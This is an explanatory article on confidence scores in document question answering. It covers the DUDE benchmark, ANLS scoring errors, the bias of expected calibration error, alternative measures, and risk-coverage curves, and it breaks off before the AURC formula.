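# Confidence calibration in document question answering: calibration error, risk-coverage curves and token-score aggregation

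## Document questions, correct answers and confidence scores

Document question answering is the task of answering a question, asked in ordinary language, from the contents of a document such as an invoice, a contract or an annual report. The answer is usually a few words long. Many systems also give each answer a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. A company that handles thousands of documents a day can use the score to decide which answers a person should check. Whether the score can be trusted for this depends partly on how the system computes it and partly on what researchers count as a correct answer when they test it.

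Suppose a supplier sends a three-page scanned invoice. Line items fill the first two pages, and the total, $4,318.50, is at the bottom of the third. The accounts software sends the system the question "What is the total amount due?" and the system returns "$4,318.50".

To answer a question about a page image, the system has to turn the image into text. Many systems use optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the characters in the image and records each word's position. If OCR misreads a smudged 1 as a 7, every later step works from the wrong figure. Other models have no separate OCR step. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), which studies attacks on these OCR-free models, describes how they take in the page image and the question and write the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a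 word or part of a word. "$4,318.50" might take five or six tokens.

Some models answer by copying text from the document. They score possible start and end positions and return the text between the best pair. *Meeting Expectations* (Van Landeghem, 2023), a seminar on automating document work, compares this design with models that generate their answers. A copying model can pick the wrong amount from an invoice, but it cannot return an amount that is absent from the text it received. A generating model can answer "How many items cost more than $500?" with "3" even if that number isn't on the page, but it can also produce an invoice total that isn't there.

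### Why a business wants a score for each answer

An extraction system saves little work if a person checks every answer, but if nobody checks, wrong amounts go out as payments. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERDICT* that because each field sent to review costs money, a firm should send only the fields that need it, which requires a score on which it can set a threshold. VERDICT adds to an existing extraction system without changing it. It locates each extracted value on the page and estimates how likely the value and the location are to be correct.

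Van Landeghem, who works for a company that sells document automation, gives an example from insurance. The system reads a customer's letter and extracts what the customer wants, the policy number and the licence plate. For one letter the three confidence scores are 99%, 95% and 98%, and the software acts on its own. For another they are 98%, 95% and 75%, and the letter goes to a person. Any review threshold between 75% and 95% would separate the two letters. The example works only if an answer scored 75% is in fact more likely to be wrong than one scored 98%.

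### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and ranking. Scores are well calibrated when they match the share of answers that are correct, so 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. They rank well when correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values. A system can be well calibrated but rank poorly, or the reverse.

If a system gives all of its 1,000 answers a confidence score of 0.8 and 800 of them are correct, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But they are useless for choosing which answers to check, because they are all the same.

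A second system gives each of its 800 correct answers a score of 0.99 and each of its 200 wrong answers a score of 0.97. A threshold of 0.98 catches every error, but the scores are poorly calibrated because every answer scored 0.97 is wrong.

The second fault is easier to fix. With some labelled answers, an engineer can fit a recalibration, a mapping from raw scores to better estimates of the chance that an answer is correct. This will push the 0.97 down towards zero, but no mapping can separate a thousand identical scores. Harikrishnan and colleagues therefore choose among versions of their system by how well they rank answers, and recalibrate afterwards. Van Landeghem also treats ranking and calibration as independent requirements, and adds that ranking is more useful in practice.

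A system can have a low calibration error and a high AUROC and still leave almost every field for human review. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained a score for whether their system had found the right place on the page for each value. On one set of forms, the version whose locating model had no special training found the right place for only 1.9% of fields. Its calibration error was 0.006, where 0 is perfect. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.980, where guessing gives 0.5. These figures were good because the scores were accurately low for almost every field, but the system could accept only 1% of fields without review.

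### The DUDE benchmark

Researchers seldom measured confidence calibration in document question answering before 2023. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (Van Landeghem et al., 2023) introduced DUDE, a benchmark that scores confidence as well as accuracy.

DUDE has 5,019 documents and 41,541 questions. The documents date from 1860 to 2022 and come from public archives. Some are scans and others were created digitally. They average 5.72 pages, whereas the earlier DocVQA benchmark used single pages and only questions whose answers a system could copy from the text. DUDE has a wider range of questions, such as how many text columns a page has or which page contains the largest table. The test set, on which models compete, has 11,448 questions.

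The answers fall into four types. Extractive answers, which appear word for word in the document, make up 42.39%. Abstractive answers, which the system has to compose or work out, make up 38.25%, and lists make up 6.62%. The remaining 12.74% of questions have no answer in the document, for instance because they ask for the value of an empty table cell, and the system should give no answer to them. The average answer is 3.35 tokens long. These tokens are probably words as split by OCR, so a model's own tokenizer would produce somewhat more. The standard deviation is 6.1, nearly twice the average, because most answers are very short and a few are long.

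People wrote the reference answers, so the answers reflect their formatting habits. Crowd workers proposed questions with answers, and other workers then answered most of them again. If the two answers were nearly identical as strings, the question-answer pair went into the dataset. If they differed, more experienced workers decided. Five linguists with doctorates wrote most of the unanswerable questions and reviewed the test set.

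The DUDE paper argues that production systems estimate confidence to decide which documents can skip human review, while research on document understanding "rarely reports any confidence evaluation". DUDE was meant to make such evaluation the default, so it reports two metrics besides accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) improves when a system makes fewer errors and gives those errors its lowest confidence scores.

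### When an answer counts as correct

Both figures need a verdict on every answer, right or wrong. DUDE takes the verdict from a string comparison called ANLS, average normalized Levenshtein similarity. It starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) prints the standard formula:

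similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

If a question has several accepted answers, the scorer uses the best match. A similarity under 0.5 becomes zero, and anything higher is kept as partial credit. The ANLS score is the average over all questions, often multiplied by 100. The DUDE paper prints the formula with the subtraction in the wrong place, but its worked examples fit the standard form. For a list, the scorer first finds the best pairing of predicted and true items. The system gives one confidence score for the whole list.

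ECE and AURC don't use partial credit, so the ANLS cut-off also determines which answers are correct. An answer with a similarity above 0.5 counts as correct, and any other answer counts as wrong. Turning *Eagle* into *an eagle* takes three edits, and the longer string has eight characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. ECE counts this answer as fully correct, although ANLS gives it only partial credit.

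The table shows the rule applied to pairs of answers from the DUDE paper. The edit counts are calculated from the formula, assuming that capitalization doesn't matter.

| The two answers | Edits | Longer length | Similarity | Verdict for ECE | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle / an eagle | 3 | 8 | 0.625 | correct | yes |
| 62% / 62 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | correct | yes |
| 1958-04-29 / 4-29-58 | 8 | 10 | 0.20 | wrong | yes |
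| Clemson University, Clemson South Carolina / Clemson University | 24 | 42 | 0.43 | wrong | yes, with the place added |
| $5 / $5 per hour. | 10 | 12 | 0.17 | wrong | yes |
| 75% / 76% | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | correct | no |
| 75% / 45% | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | correct | no |

The scorer rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. It gives no credit for a correct date written in a different format from the reference answer, but accepts 45% for a chart value of 75%.

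The problem is worst for numbers, because one wrong character can change the whole value, but the formula counts it as one character among many. If the system reads the invoice total as "$4,378.50", one of the nine characters is wrong, so the similarity is 0.89 and the answer counts as correct even though it is $60 too high. If the system reads "$5" as "$7", the similarity is exactly 0.5, which earns half credit under DUDE's version of ANLS but counts as wrong for ECE.

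The human score shows how much ANLS can penalize correct answers for their wording. When the linguists answered test questions on documents they had not reviewed before, they scored 74.76 ANLS points out of 100. They did best on unanswerable questions (83.33) and abstractive ones (81.95), and worst on extractive ones (67.58), where they only had to find the text. This order seems to reflect answer format more than difficulty, since abstractive answers are mostly numbers, colours, or yes and no, which leave little room for different wording.

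The missing 25 points, though, can't all be attributed to the scorer. The DUDE paper attributes them to answer format and gives examples, but doesn't report how many losses were of that kind. Some were arguably the linguists' own mistakes. For example, when asked where a document had been printed, one linguist wrote "India" where the reference answer was "New Delhi, India". Partial credit also lowers the average for answers that ECE would count as correct, so the share of answers wrongly marked correct or incorrect can't be calculated from the 74.76 score.

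*ANLS* (2024) proposes an extended version of the measure for generative models that also covers information extraction and more complex outputs. The survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025) describes a variant that compares the reference with the best-matching part of the prediction, so the last ten characters of "$5 per hour." would no longer lower its score. The original measure is still used with its 0.5 cut-off, for example in *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which cautions that a higher score need not mean more exact answers.

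ANLS fails for long answers. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) applied it to a benchmark whose reference answers are whole paragraphs. The scores were between 0 and 8.7 out of 100, while a separate judge gave the same answers between 37 and 92. The problem is much less severe on DUDE because its answers are short, but it affects DUDE's longer answers more than the dataset's averages suggest.

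### What scorer errors do to a confidence score

If a scorer marks an answer wrongly, the evaluation of that answer's confidence score is wrong too. In a plausible hypothetical case, a system gives 1,000 answers a confidence score of 0.95, and 950 of them are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the scorer rejects a tenth of the correct answers because of their format and accepts no wrong ones, it counts 855 as correct. Measured accuracy is then 85.5%, and the system appears overconfident by 9.5 percentage points.

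The scorer can also accept wrong answers, which matters more at low confidence scores, where more answers are wrong. Suppose it accepts a fifth of them, just as it accepted 45% when the correct answer was 75%. At a score of 0.95, there are only 50 wrong answers, so measured accuracy rises only to 86.5%. If 1,000 answers have a score of 0.30 and 300 are correct, the scorer accepts 270 of the correct answers and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 41%. The same scorer therefore makes a well-calibrated system look overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones. Both error rates are assumptions. Nobody has published them for DUDE, so it is unknown how much of any reported calibration error comes from the scorer.

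Ranking, as measured by AUROC, is more robust to mistakes in the correctness verdicts, but only up to a point. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that mistakes unrelated to the confidence scores make AUROC noisier and, in the worst case, push it towards 0.5, but don't favour any method of computing confidence. If the mistakes and the scores share a common cause, however, the comparison between methods is systematically biased.

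They found that answer length was the common cause. They compared eight confidence methods on four question-answering datasets with four models, changing only the rule that decided which answers were correct. The ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Under several rules based on word overlap or on a numerical comparison of meaning, answer length alone performed fairly well as a confidence score. With a language model as judge, it came last. Human labels for 450 of the answers agreed best with the model-based judges. Much of the trouble with the other rules came from the cut-off, because a small shift in it could greatly change their agreement with the human labels, and the best value differed from task to task.

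ANLS was not among the rules they tested, but the same mechanism can apply to it. "$5 per hour." gets a lower score because it is long. Some confidence scores also fall as an answer gets longer, because they multiply more probabilities together. Such a method would give the wordy answer low confidence, the scorer would mark the answer wrong, and the method would get credit for detecting an error that did not exist. It is unclear how much this happens on DUDE, though the short answers should limit it.

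### Whether the answer comes from the right place

String comparison also ignores where an answer came from. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, propose to score that as well. Their measure, SMuDGE, uses the OCR output to find both the system's answer and the true answer on the page. It measures the distance *d* between the two places, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and turns it into a location score:

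g = e^(−d / (1 − d))

The location score is 1 when the places coincide and falls quickly as they move apart. An answer that the method cannot find on the page gets a distance of 1 and a score of zero.

A second score, *m*, compares the strings. It uses the usual similarity measure for text but requires numbers to match, with some allowance for units such as thousands or millions. If an answer contains both text and numbers, a wrong number makes *m* zero. The final score is αm + (1 − α)g, where the user chooses the weight α. The paper mostly sets α to 0.25, so the location score, *g*, gets three quarters of the weight.

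This fixes several of the failures above. When the question asks for the date of a letter, string similarity gives "The date of the letter is August 1, 1983." a score of 0 because the sentence is much longer than the reference, while SMuDGE gives it 0.97. When the question asks which age group uses social media most, the reference is "18-29 year olds". String similarity gives the wrong answer "18-24 year olds" 0.93, and SMuDGE gives it 0. Three researchers judged pairs of answers where the two measures disagreed about which was better, and they sided with SMuDGE in most cases on each of the three benchmarks tested. They judged only these disputed pairs, 180 after filtering, so the result gives little indication of how often the choice of measure matters.

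Nourbakhsh and colleagues also report that, across the models on DUDE's leaderboard, a higher SMuDGE score went with a lower ECE when location had most of the weight. The link vanished at about α = 0.5. They chose α = 0.25 because it made the link strongest for most types of question, so the strength of the reported link is partly a result of that choice. The correlation is also between whole models, so it does not show that a firm could trust the confidence score on a single answer more because the answer was well located.

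The weighted sum can give wrong answers high scores, which is a problem when it is used to judge correctness in tests of confidence scores. For the reference "up to 12 milligrams", the misreading "up to 1z milligrams" scores zero for the match and full marks for location, a total of 0.75. An invoice total with one wrong digit, read from exactly the right spot, could score the same. That score may fairly reflect the model's reading skills, but the payment would still be wrong. The method also covers only answers that form a single stretch of text on the page, which excludes DUDE's abstractive, list and unanswerable questions.

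Under the stricter rule in *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system gets credit only if it gives the right answer and marks the region that supports it. The paper tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about documents that average 40.6 pages. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, scored 76.0 out of 100, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5. On the answer alone, they scored 86.1 and 72.3. Some of the gap may come from models writing box coordinates incorrectly rather than reading the wrong passage. Either way, a reviewer who followed the open model's citations would often land in the wrong place even though the answer was right.

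Harikrishnan and colleagues conclude that one number cannot cover both failures, and their system gives separate probabilities that the value is correct and that the marked region is correct. In their data, the two failures did not always occur together. Among 8,854 fields where the locating model missed the right place, the value score still ranked correct values above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.918, almost as well as where the location was right.

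## Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a system's confidence scores are from perfect calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal definition of perfect calibration for systems that sort inputs into classes. It carries over to answers:

P(answer is correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

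The left side is the chance that an answer is correct, given that its score is p. If a system falls short of this, its true calibration error is the average distance between the two sides:

true calibration error = E | P(correct | score) − score |

Here E is the average over all the scores the system gives. No finite test can measure this directly, because scores can take any value between 0 and 1. If only one test answer has a score of 0.8137, the observed accuracy at that score is either 0% or 100%.

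### The binned estimate

ECE gets round this by pooling answers with similar scores. The evaluator divides the answers into bins by score, works out the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps between them, with more weight for larger bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number of answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses "ECE" only for the true error and calls this sum "Binning ECE", but in document question answering, ECE nearly always means the sum.

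Guo and colleagues, who credit expected calibration error (ECE) to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, used it to show that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On one set of images, the average confidence of a five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) described ECE with 15 equal-width bins as the most popular way to measure calibration error. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) still describes ECE as the most common measure.

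A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a bar or point for each bin. A perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin. A large gap from the diagonal may come from three answers or three thousand, so many papers print a histogram of the scores next to the diagram.

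### A worked example

Suppose a system answers ten questions with these confidence scores: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The third, seventh, ninth and tenth answers are wrong, so accuracy is 60%. The table shows the gaps for two bins of five answers and for five bins of two.

| Scores in the bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two bins** | | | |
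| 0.95 to 0.80 | 0.884 | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| 0.70 to 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| **Five bins** | | | |
| 0.95, 0.92 | 0.935 | 1.00 | 0.065 |
| 0.90, 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.80, 0.70 | 0.750 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.60, 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.40, 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.00 | 0.350 |

For the same answers and scores, ECE is (0.084 + 0.100) / 2 = 0.092 with two bins and 1.09 / 5 = 0.218 with five, more than twice as high.

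The expected calibration error is 0.092 with two bins, the same as with one. The system is overconfident in both bins, so the weighted gaps add up to the difference between overall confidence (0.692) and overall accuracy (0.600). With five bins, the system is overconfident in some and underconfident in others, and the gaps no longer cancel. Giving every answer its own bin would raise the error to 0.348, but accuracy in each bin could then only be 0 or 1.

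### Choices that change the result

The table uses equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Equal-width bins each cover a score interval of the same length. Five equal-width bins would put the four highest-scoring answers in one bin, leave the lowest bin empty and give an ECE of 0.192.

Equal-width bins work badly when scores bunch together. Roelofs and colleagues found that image classifiers gave most of their answers scores near 1, so most answers landed in the top bin and the lower bins held too few to measure accuracy reliably. In their simulations, which used score patterns copied from ten real classifiers, equal-mass bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true calibration error. They also cite a 2019 study by Nixon and colleagues, in which equal-mass bins gave more consistent rankings of recalibration methods. But *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Zhao and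 colleagues, 2022) found little difference between the two kinds of bin in systems that answer questions from Wikipedia.

The norm determines how much large gaps count. The L1 norm, used in the formula above, averages the absolute gaps. The L2 norm squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a few badly calibrated bins have more influence. With five equal-mass bins, the ten answers have an L2 error of 0.258 and an L1 error of 0.218. Roelofs and colleagues use L2 because very poorly calibrated answers tend to do the most harm. ECEs from different papers can be compared only if the norm, the number of bins and the kind of bin all match.

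Another variant replaces the mean confidence in each bin with the bin's midpoint. This saves a calculation and changes the result little when there are many narrow bins. For the ten answers in five equal-width bins, it gives 0.180 instead of 0.192. But it can give a nonzero error for a perfectly calibrated system. Suppose a system scores every answer at 0.99 and 99% of them are correct. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the top bin, whose midpoint is 0.95, so the calculated error is 0.04 instead of zero.

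### Too few bins and too many

With too few bins, ECE misses real calibration errors. If a system is overconfident at scores of 0.82 and underconfident at 0.88, a bin that covers both can look well calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any set of bins, a case can be constructed in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In the paper's test on an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

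With too many bins, each one holds few answers, and chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) treats the number of bins as a resolution setting. Once the bins are narrow enough to show the miscalibration, adding more only makes it harder to distinguish from noise.

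Both problems shrink as the test set grows. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) gives conditions under which binned ECE converges to the true calibration error: the number of answers must grow, the bins must become narrower, and the probability of being correct must change smoothly with the score. These conditions don't establish how close the estimate is for a benchmark of a given size.

### Noise in DUDE's setting

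DUDE uses 100 equal-mass bins and the L1 norm. According to *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation*, 100 is close to the square root of the number of test questions, and equal-mass bins avoid some known faults of equal-width ones. With 11,448 test questions, each bin holds about 114 answers.

In a perfectly calibrated system, a bin might hold 114 answers, each with an 80% chance of being correct. If the answers are independent, the bin's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 114), or 3.7 percentage points. If chance deviations also follow a bell curve, the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, so chance alone will produce an average gap of about 3 points between confidence and accuracy.

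The table extends the calculation to a perfectly calibrated system whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Test questions | Bins | Answers per bin | Expected ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,448 (DUDE test set) | 100 | 114 | 2.9 |
| 11,448 (DUDE test set) | 15 | 763 | 1.1 |
| 6,315 (DUDE validation set) | 100 | 63 | 3.9 |
| 2,462 (DUDE diagnostic subset) | 100 | 25 | 6.3 |

On the full test set, a perfectly calibrated system would still have a measured expected calibration error of roughly 3 points. This is a bias, because a new test set of the same size would nearly always give between 2.5 and 3.4 points. DUDE has about nine test questions per document, so its answers aren't fully independent, which could increase the noise somewhat.

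Research on estimator bias agrees with this figure. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives an expected squared error of about K / (6n) for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores, where K is the number of bins and n is a large number of answers. For DUDE, this is 0.00146, or a root-mean-square gap of 3.8 points, which corresponds to an average absolute gap of about 3 points. Kumar and colleagues also find that the bias in the squared error is proportional to the number of bins divided by the number of answers. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the bias to using the same answers both to estimate the accuracy in each bin and to measure the distance from it.

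Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because people use the measure to confirm good calibration. They also found that reliably detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers, and that with fewer than 500 answers, the error had to exceed 10 points. These thresholds don't transfer exactly, because they are based on the L2 norm and simulated scores, but they put DUDE's test set close to the limit for detecting small errors.

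Sampling noise inflates a small ECE more than a large one, so it would be a mistake to subtract 3 points from every ECE reported on DUDE. When the true gap between confidence and accuracy is large, chance deviations increase it about as often as they reduce it, and they mostly average out. If the noise in each bin has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, a true gap of 3 points in every bin would give a measured ECE of about 3.9, while a true gap of 10 points would give almost exactly 10. The noise therefore matters when a system is already well calibrated or when two such systems have similar ECEs. Its size also depends on the confidence scores. A perfectly calibrated system that scores every answer near 0.9 would have a measured ECE of about 2.2 points, and one that scores every answer near 0.5 would have about 3.7, so a difference of 1.5 points between two good systems can arise without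 any difference in calibration.

Under DUDE's square-root rule, the noise shrinks slowly as the test set grows. The number of bins and the number of answers in each bin both grow with the square root of the test set's size, so halving the noise takes 16 times as many questions. Using 15 bins instead of 100 would cut the noise by more than half without adding questions, at the risk of more cancellation inside each bin.

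### Estimators that reduce the noise

The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from weather forecasting, subtracts the expected noise from each bin. For a bin with n_b answers and accuracy a, the corrected squared gap is:

(mean confidence − a)² − a(1 − a) / (n_b − 1)

To reach a given accuracy, the uncorrected estimate needs a number of answers proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased estimate needs only a number proportional to the square root of the number of bins. The correction can overshoot on small samples. For the ten answers in five bins, it gives a squared error of −0.034. A true squared error can't be negative, which suggests that two answers per bin are too few. The main version of the correction is for squared error, not the L1 norm that DUDE uses. For L1, Kumar and colleagues offer a correction that worked well in their experiments but has no proof.

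Roelofs and colleagues propose a method that chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with one equal-mass bin and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from the lowest bin to the highest. The method assumes that higher scores go with higher accuracy. In a test on ten image classifiers, it picked the same recalibration method as their best estimate of the true error in seven cases, while standard ECE did so in three. It did better than the debiased estimator on realistic, miscalibrated models and worse on perfectly calibrated ones, so the choice between them depends partly on how well calibrated the evaluator expects the model to be.

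Smooth estimators don't use bins. A kernel density estimator calculates the accuracy at each score from answers with nearby scores, giving more weight to the closest. This removes the jumps at bin edges, but the evaluator must choose how wide a range of scores counts as nearby. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the version they tested had the least bias of any estimator for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. *V-ECE* instead trains a classifier to predict correctness from the scores, then measures on separate answers how much the classifier's predictions improve on the original scores. A poor classifier can only lower the estimate, so noise no longer inflates it. The method needs a second set of labelled answers and may miss real calibration errors.

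### What a low ECE leaves out

Better estimators don't fix a more basic problem with ECE, which is that a constant score equal to overall accuracy can get an ECE near zero even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, likewise treat calibration and this separation as distinct properties of a language model's scores.

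*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. The confidence doesn't have to match the accuracy exactly. Suppose a system reads invoice totals correctly 95% of the time and scores every one at 0.97. Its ECE is 2 points if all the answers share a bin, but no review threshold can separate the wrong totals from the correct ones because they all have the same score.

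With equal-mass bins, the expected calibration error also depends on how the software handles tied scores. Suppose a system with 60% accuracy gives every answer a score of 0.6. If the software keeps the tied scores together, the measured error is zero. If it splits them arbitrarily to fill 100 equal bins, noise in each bin's accuracy would raise the measured error to about 3.7 points on DUDE's test set.

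Si and colleagues saw something close to a constant score in practice. Their system retrieved passages from Wikipedia and copied answers out of them. They corrected its confidence with temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter. On HotpotQA, a set of questions unlike those the system had trained on, accuracy was about 25%, and every corrected score fell between 0.1 and 0.5. The same bins held both correct and wrong answers. On the kind of questions it had trained on, one version of the system went from an ECE of 48.2 points to 2.7, which was expected because they had tuned the temperature to minimize ECE on a development set. The corrected scores matched average accuracy much better, but a user still couldn't tell which answers to trust.

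They blame this partly on the bins, which let overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. That explanation goes too far. Even a system whose scores exactly match each answer's probability of being correct has errors on single answers, because every answer is either right or wrong. If it scores a group of answers at 0.8 and 80% of them are correct, it is off by 0.2 on each correct answer and by 0.8 on each wrong one, so its average error is 0.32. Those errors should cancel, since the score is meant to match the share of correct answers in the group.

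A bigger worry for document questions is that underconfidence on one type of answer can cancel overconfidence on another. For example, if 100 extractive and 100 abstractive answers all have a score of 0.7, and 90% of the extractive answers and 50% of the abstractive ones are correct, the bin's accuracy is 70% and its gap is zero. More bins won't reveal the problem because the scores are identical. The evaluator has to calculate ECE separately for each type of answer, which leaves fewer answers and more noise in each calculation.

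### Brier score, MacroCE and maximum calibration error

Several other measures address these weaknesses. The table shows how they differ by comparing three ways of scoring 1,000 hypothetical answers, leaving out sampling noise. The answers fall into two groups of 500, with 90% correct in one and 30% in the other, so overall accuracy is 60%.

| Confidence scores | ECE | Maximum calibration error | Brier score | MacroCE |
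|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Lower values are better in every column. The scores in the first row are the most informative because they separate the groups and give the right odds for each.

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where one badly calibrated range of scores could do serious harm even if the average gap is small. In the worked example, it is 0.100 with two bins and 0.375 with five. It avoids ECE's averaging but still has the constant-score problem, and it is much more sensitive to noise than ECE. With DUDE's 100 bins, the largest chance deviation is far bigger than the average one, so a perfectly calibrated system with evenly spread scores would typically show a maximum error of about 11 points.

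The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. As Kumar and colleagues explain, it equals the squared calibration error plus a sharpness term, and this term is smaller when the scores separate answers that are likely to be correct from those that are unlikely to be. In the table, the scores of 1 and 0 have a squared calibration error of 0.05 and a sharpness term of 0.15. The constant score has no calibration error, but its sharpness term is 0.24. Of the four measures, only the Brier score ranks the first row ahead of both others.

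The drawback of the Brier score is that it depends heavily on accuracy. A system that is correct 95% of the time and scores every answer at 0.95 has a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than the first row of the table, though its identical scores are useless for choosing which answers to check. Si and colleagues object to the measure because wrong answers hardly affect the average when they are rare. The Brier score gives a fairer comparison between confidence scores for the same set of answers. It also can't show by itself whether a poor result comes from bad calibration, weak separation or a hard set of questions.

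Si and colleagues designed MacroCE, short for macro-average calibration error, to give wrong answers equal weight however rare they are:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − score over correct answers + average of score over wrong answers)

MacroCE is exactly 0.5 for any constant score and 0.38 for the ten answers in the worked example. When Si and colleagues resampled their data to give accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, MacroCE stayed stable while ECE changed a great deal. MacroCE also showed the limits of temperature scaling, going from 44.2 points to 44.4 for the version whose ECE fell from 48.2 to 2.7.

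But MacroCE doesn't measure calibration. It equals (1 − d)/2, where d is the average score of correct answers minus the average score of wrong ones. Lowering every score by 0.1 leaves d and MacroCE unchanged, even if it ruins the calibration. Exaggerating the scores can also improve MacroCE. It is lowest when every answer with a better-than-average chance of being correct gets a 1 and every other answer gets a 0, which is why the last row of the table has the best MacroCE and the worst ECE. MacroCE is also noisy when few answers are wrong, because the wrong answers together carry half the weight even if there are only 10 of them in 1,000.

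MacroCE does not measure ranking either. In the earlier example, the system that scored its correct answers at 0.99 and its wrong ones at 0.97 ranks them perfectly, but its MacroCE is 0.49, almost the same as for a constant score.

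## Risk-coverage curves and the area under them

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted answers changes as a firm accepts more answers without review. The firm sets a threshold and accepts every answer whose confidence score is at least that high. Coverage is the share of all answers that it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

coverage = accepted answers ÷ all answers

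selective risk = wrong accepted answers ÷ accepted answers

If a firm accepts 800 of 1,000 invoice totals and 16 of the 800 are wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage. It usually raises selective risk too, because the extra answers have lower scores.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace the idea of letting a system decline a case to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks and took the risk-coverage curve from a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Earlier work on neural networks had required a numerical penalty for each error and each rejected case. The curve doesn't need these penalties, which are often hard to set, for instance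 for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

### The curve for ten answers

The ten answers from the worked example of calibration error also give a risk-coverage curve. Each row of the table shows what happens if the firm sets its threshold at the score of that row's answer.

| Rank | Score | Answer | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 10% | 0 | 0 |
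| 2 | 0.92 | correct | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.85 | correct | 40% | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.80 | correct | 50% | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.70 | correct | 60% | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.50 | correct | 80% | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 0.400 |

The curve plots the last column against coverage. It jumps at each wrong answer and falls as correct answers dilute the errors. At full coverage it always equals the overall error rate, here 40%. With thousands of answers the jumps are small except at the far left, where the firm has accepted only a few answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a classifier on 10,000 images. The classifier's error rate was about 29% on all the images and about 6% on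 the half with the highest scores.

They proposed the area under the curve, AURC, as a single measure of how good the confidence scores are. With n answers sorted from the highest score to the lowest, it is the average of the selective risks:

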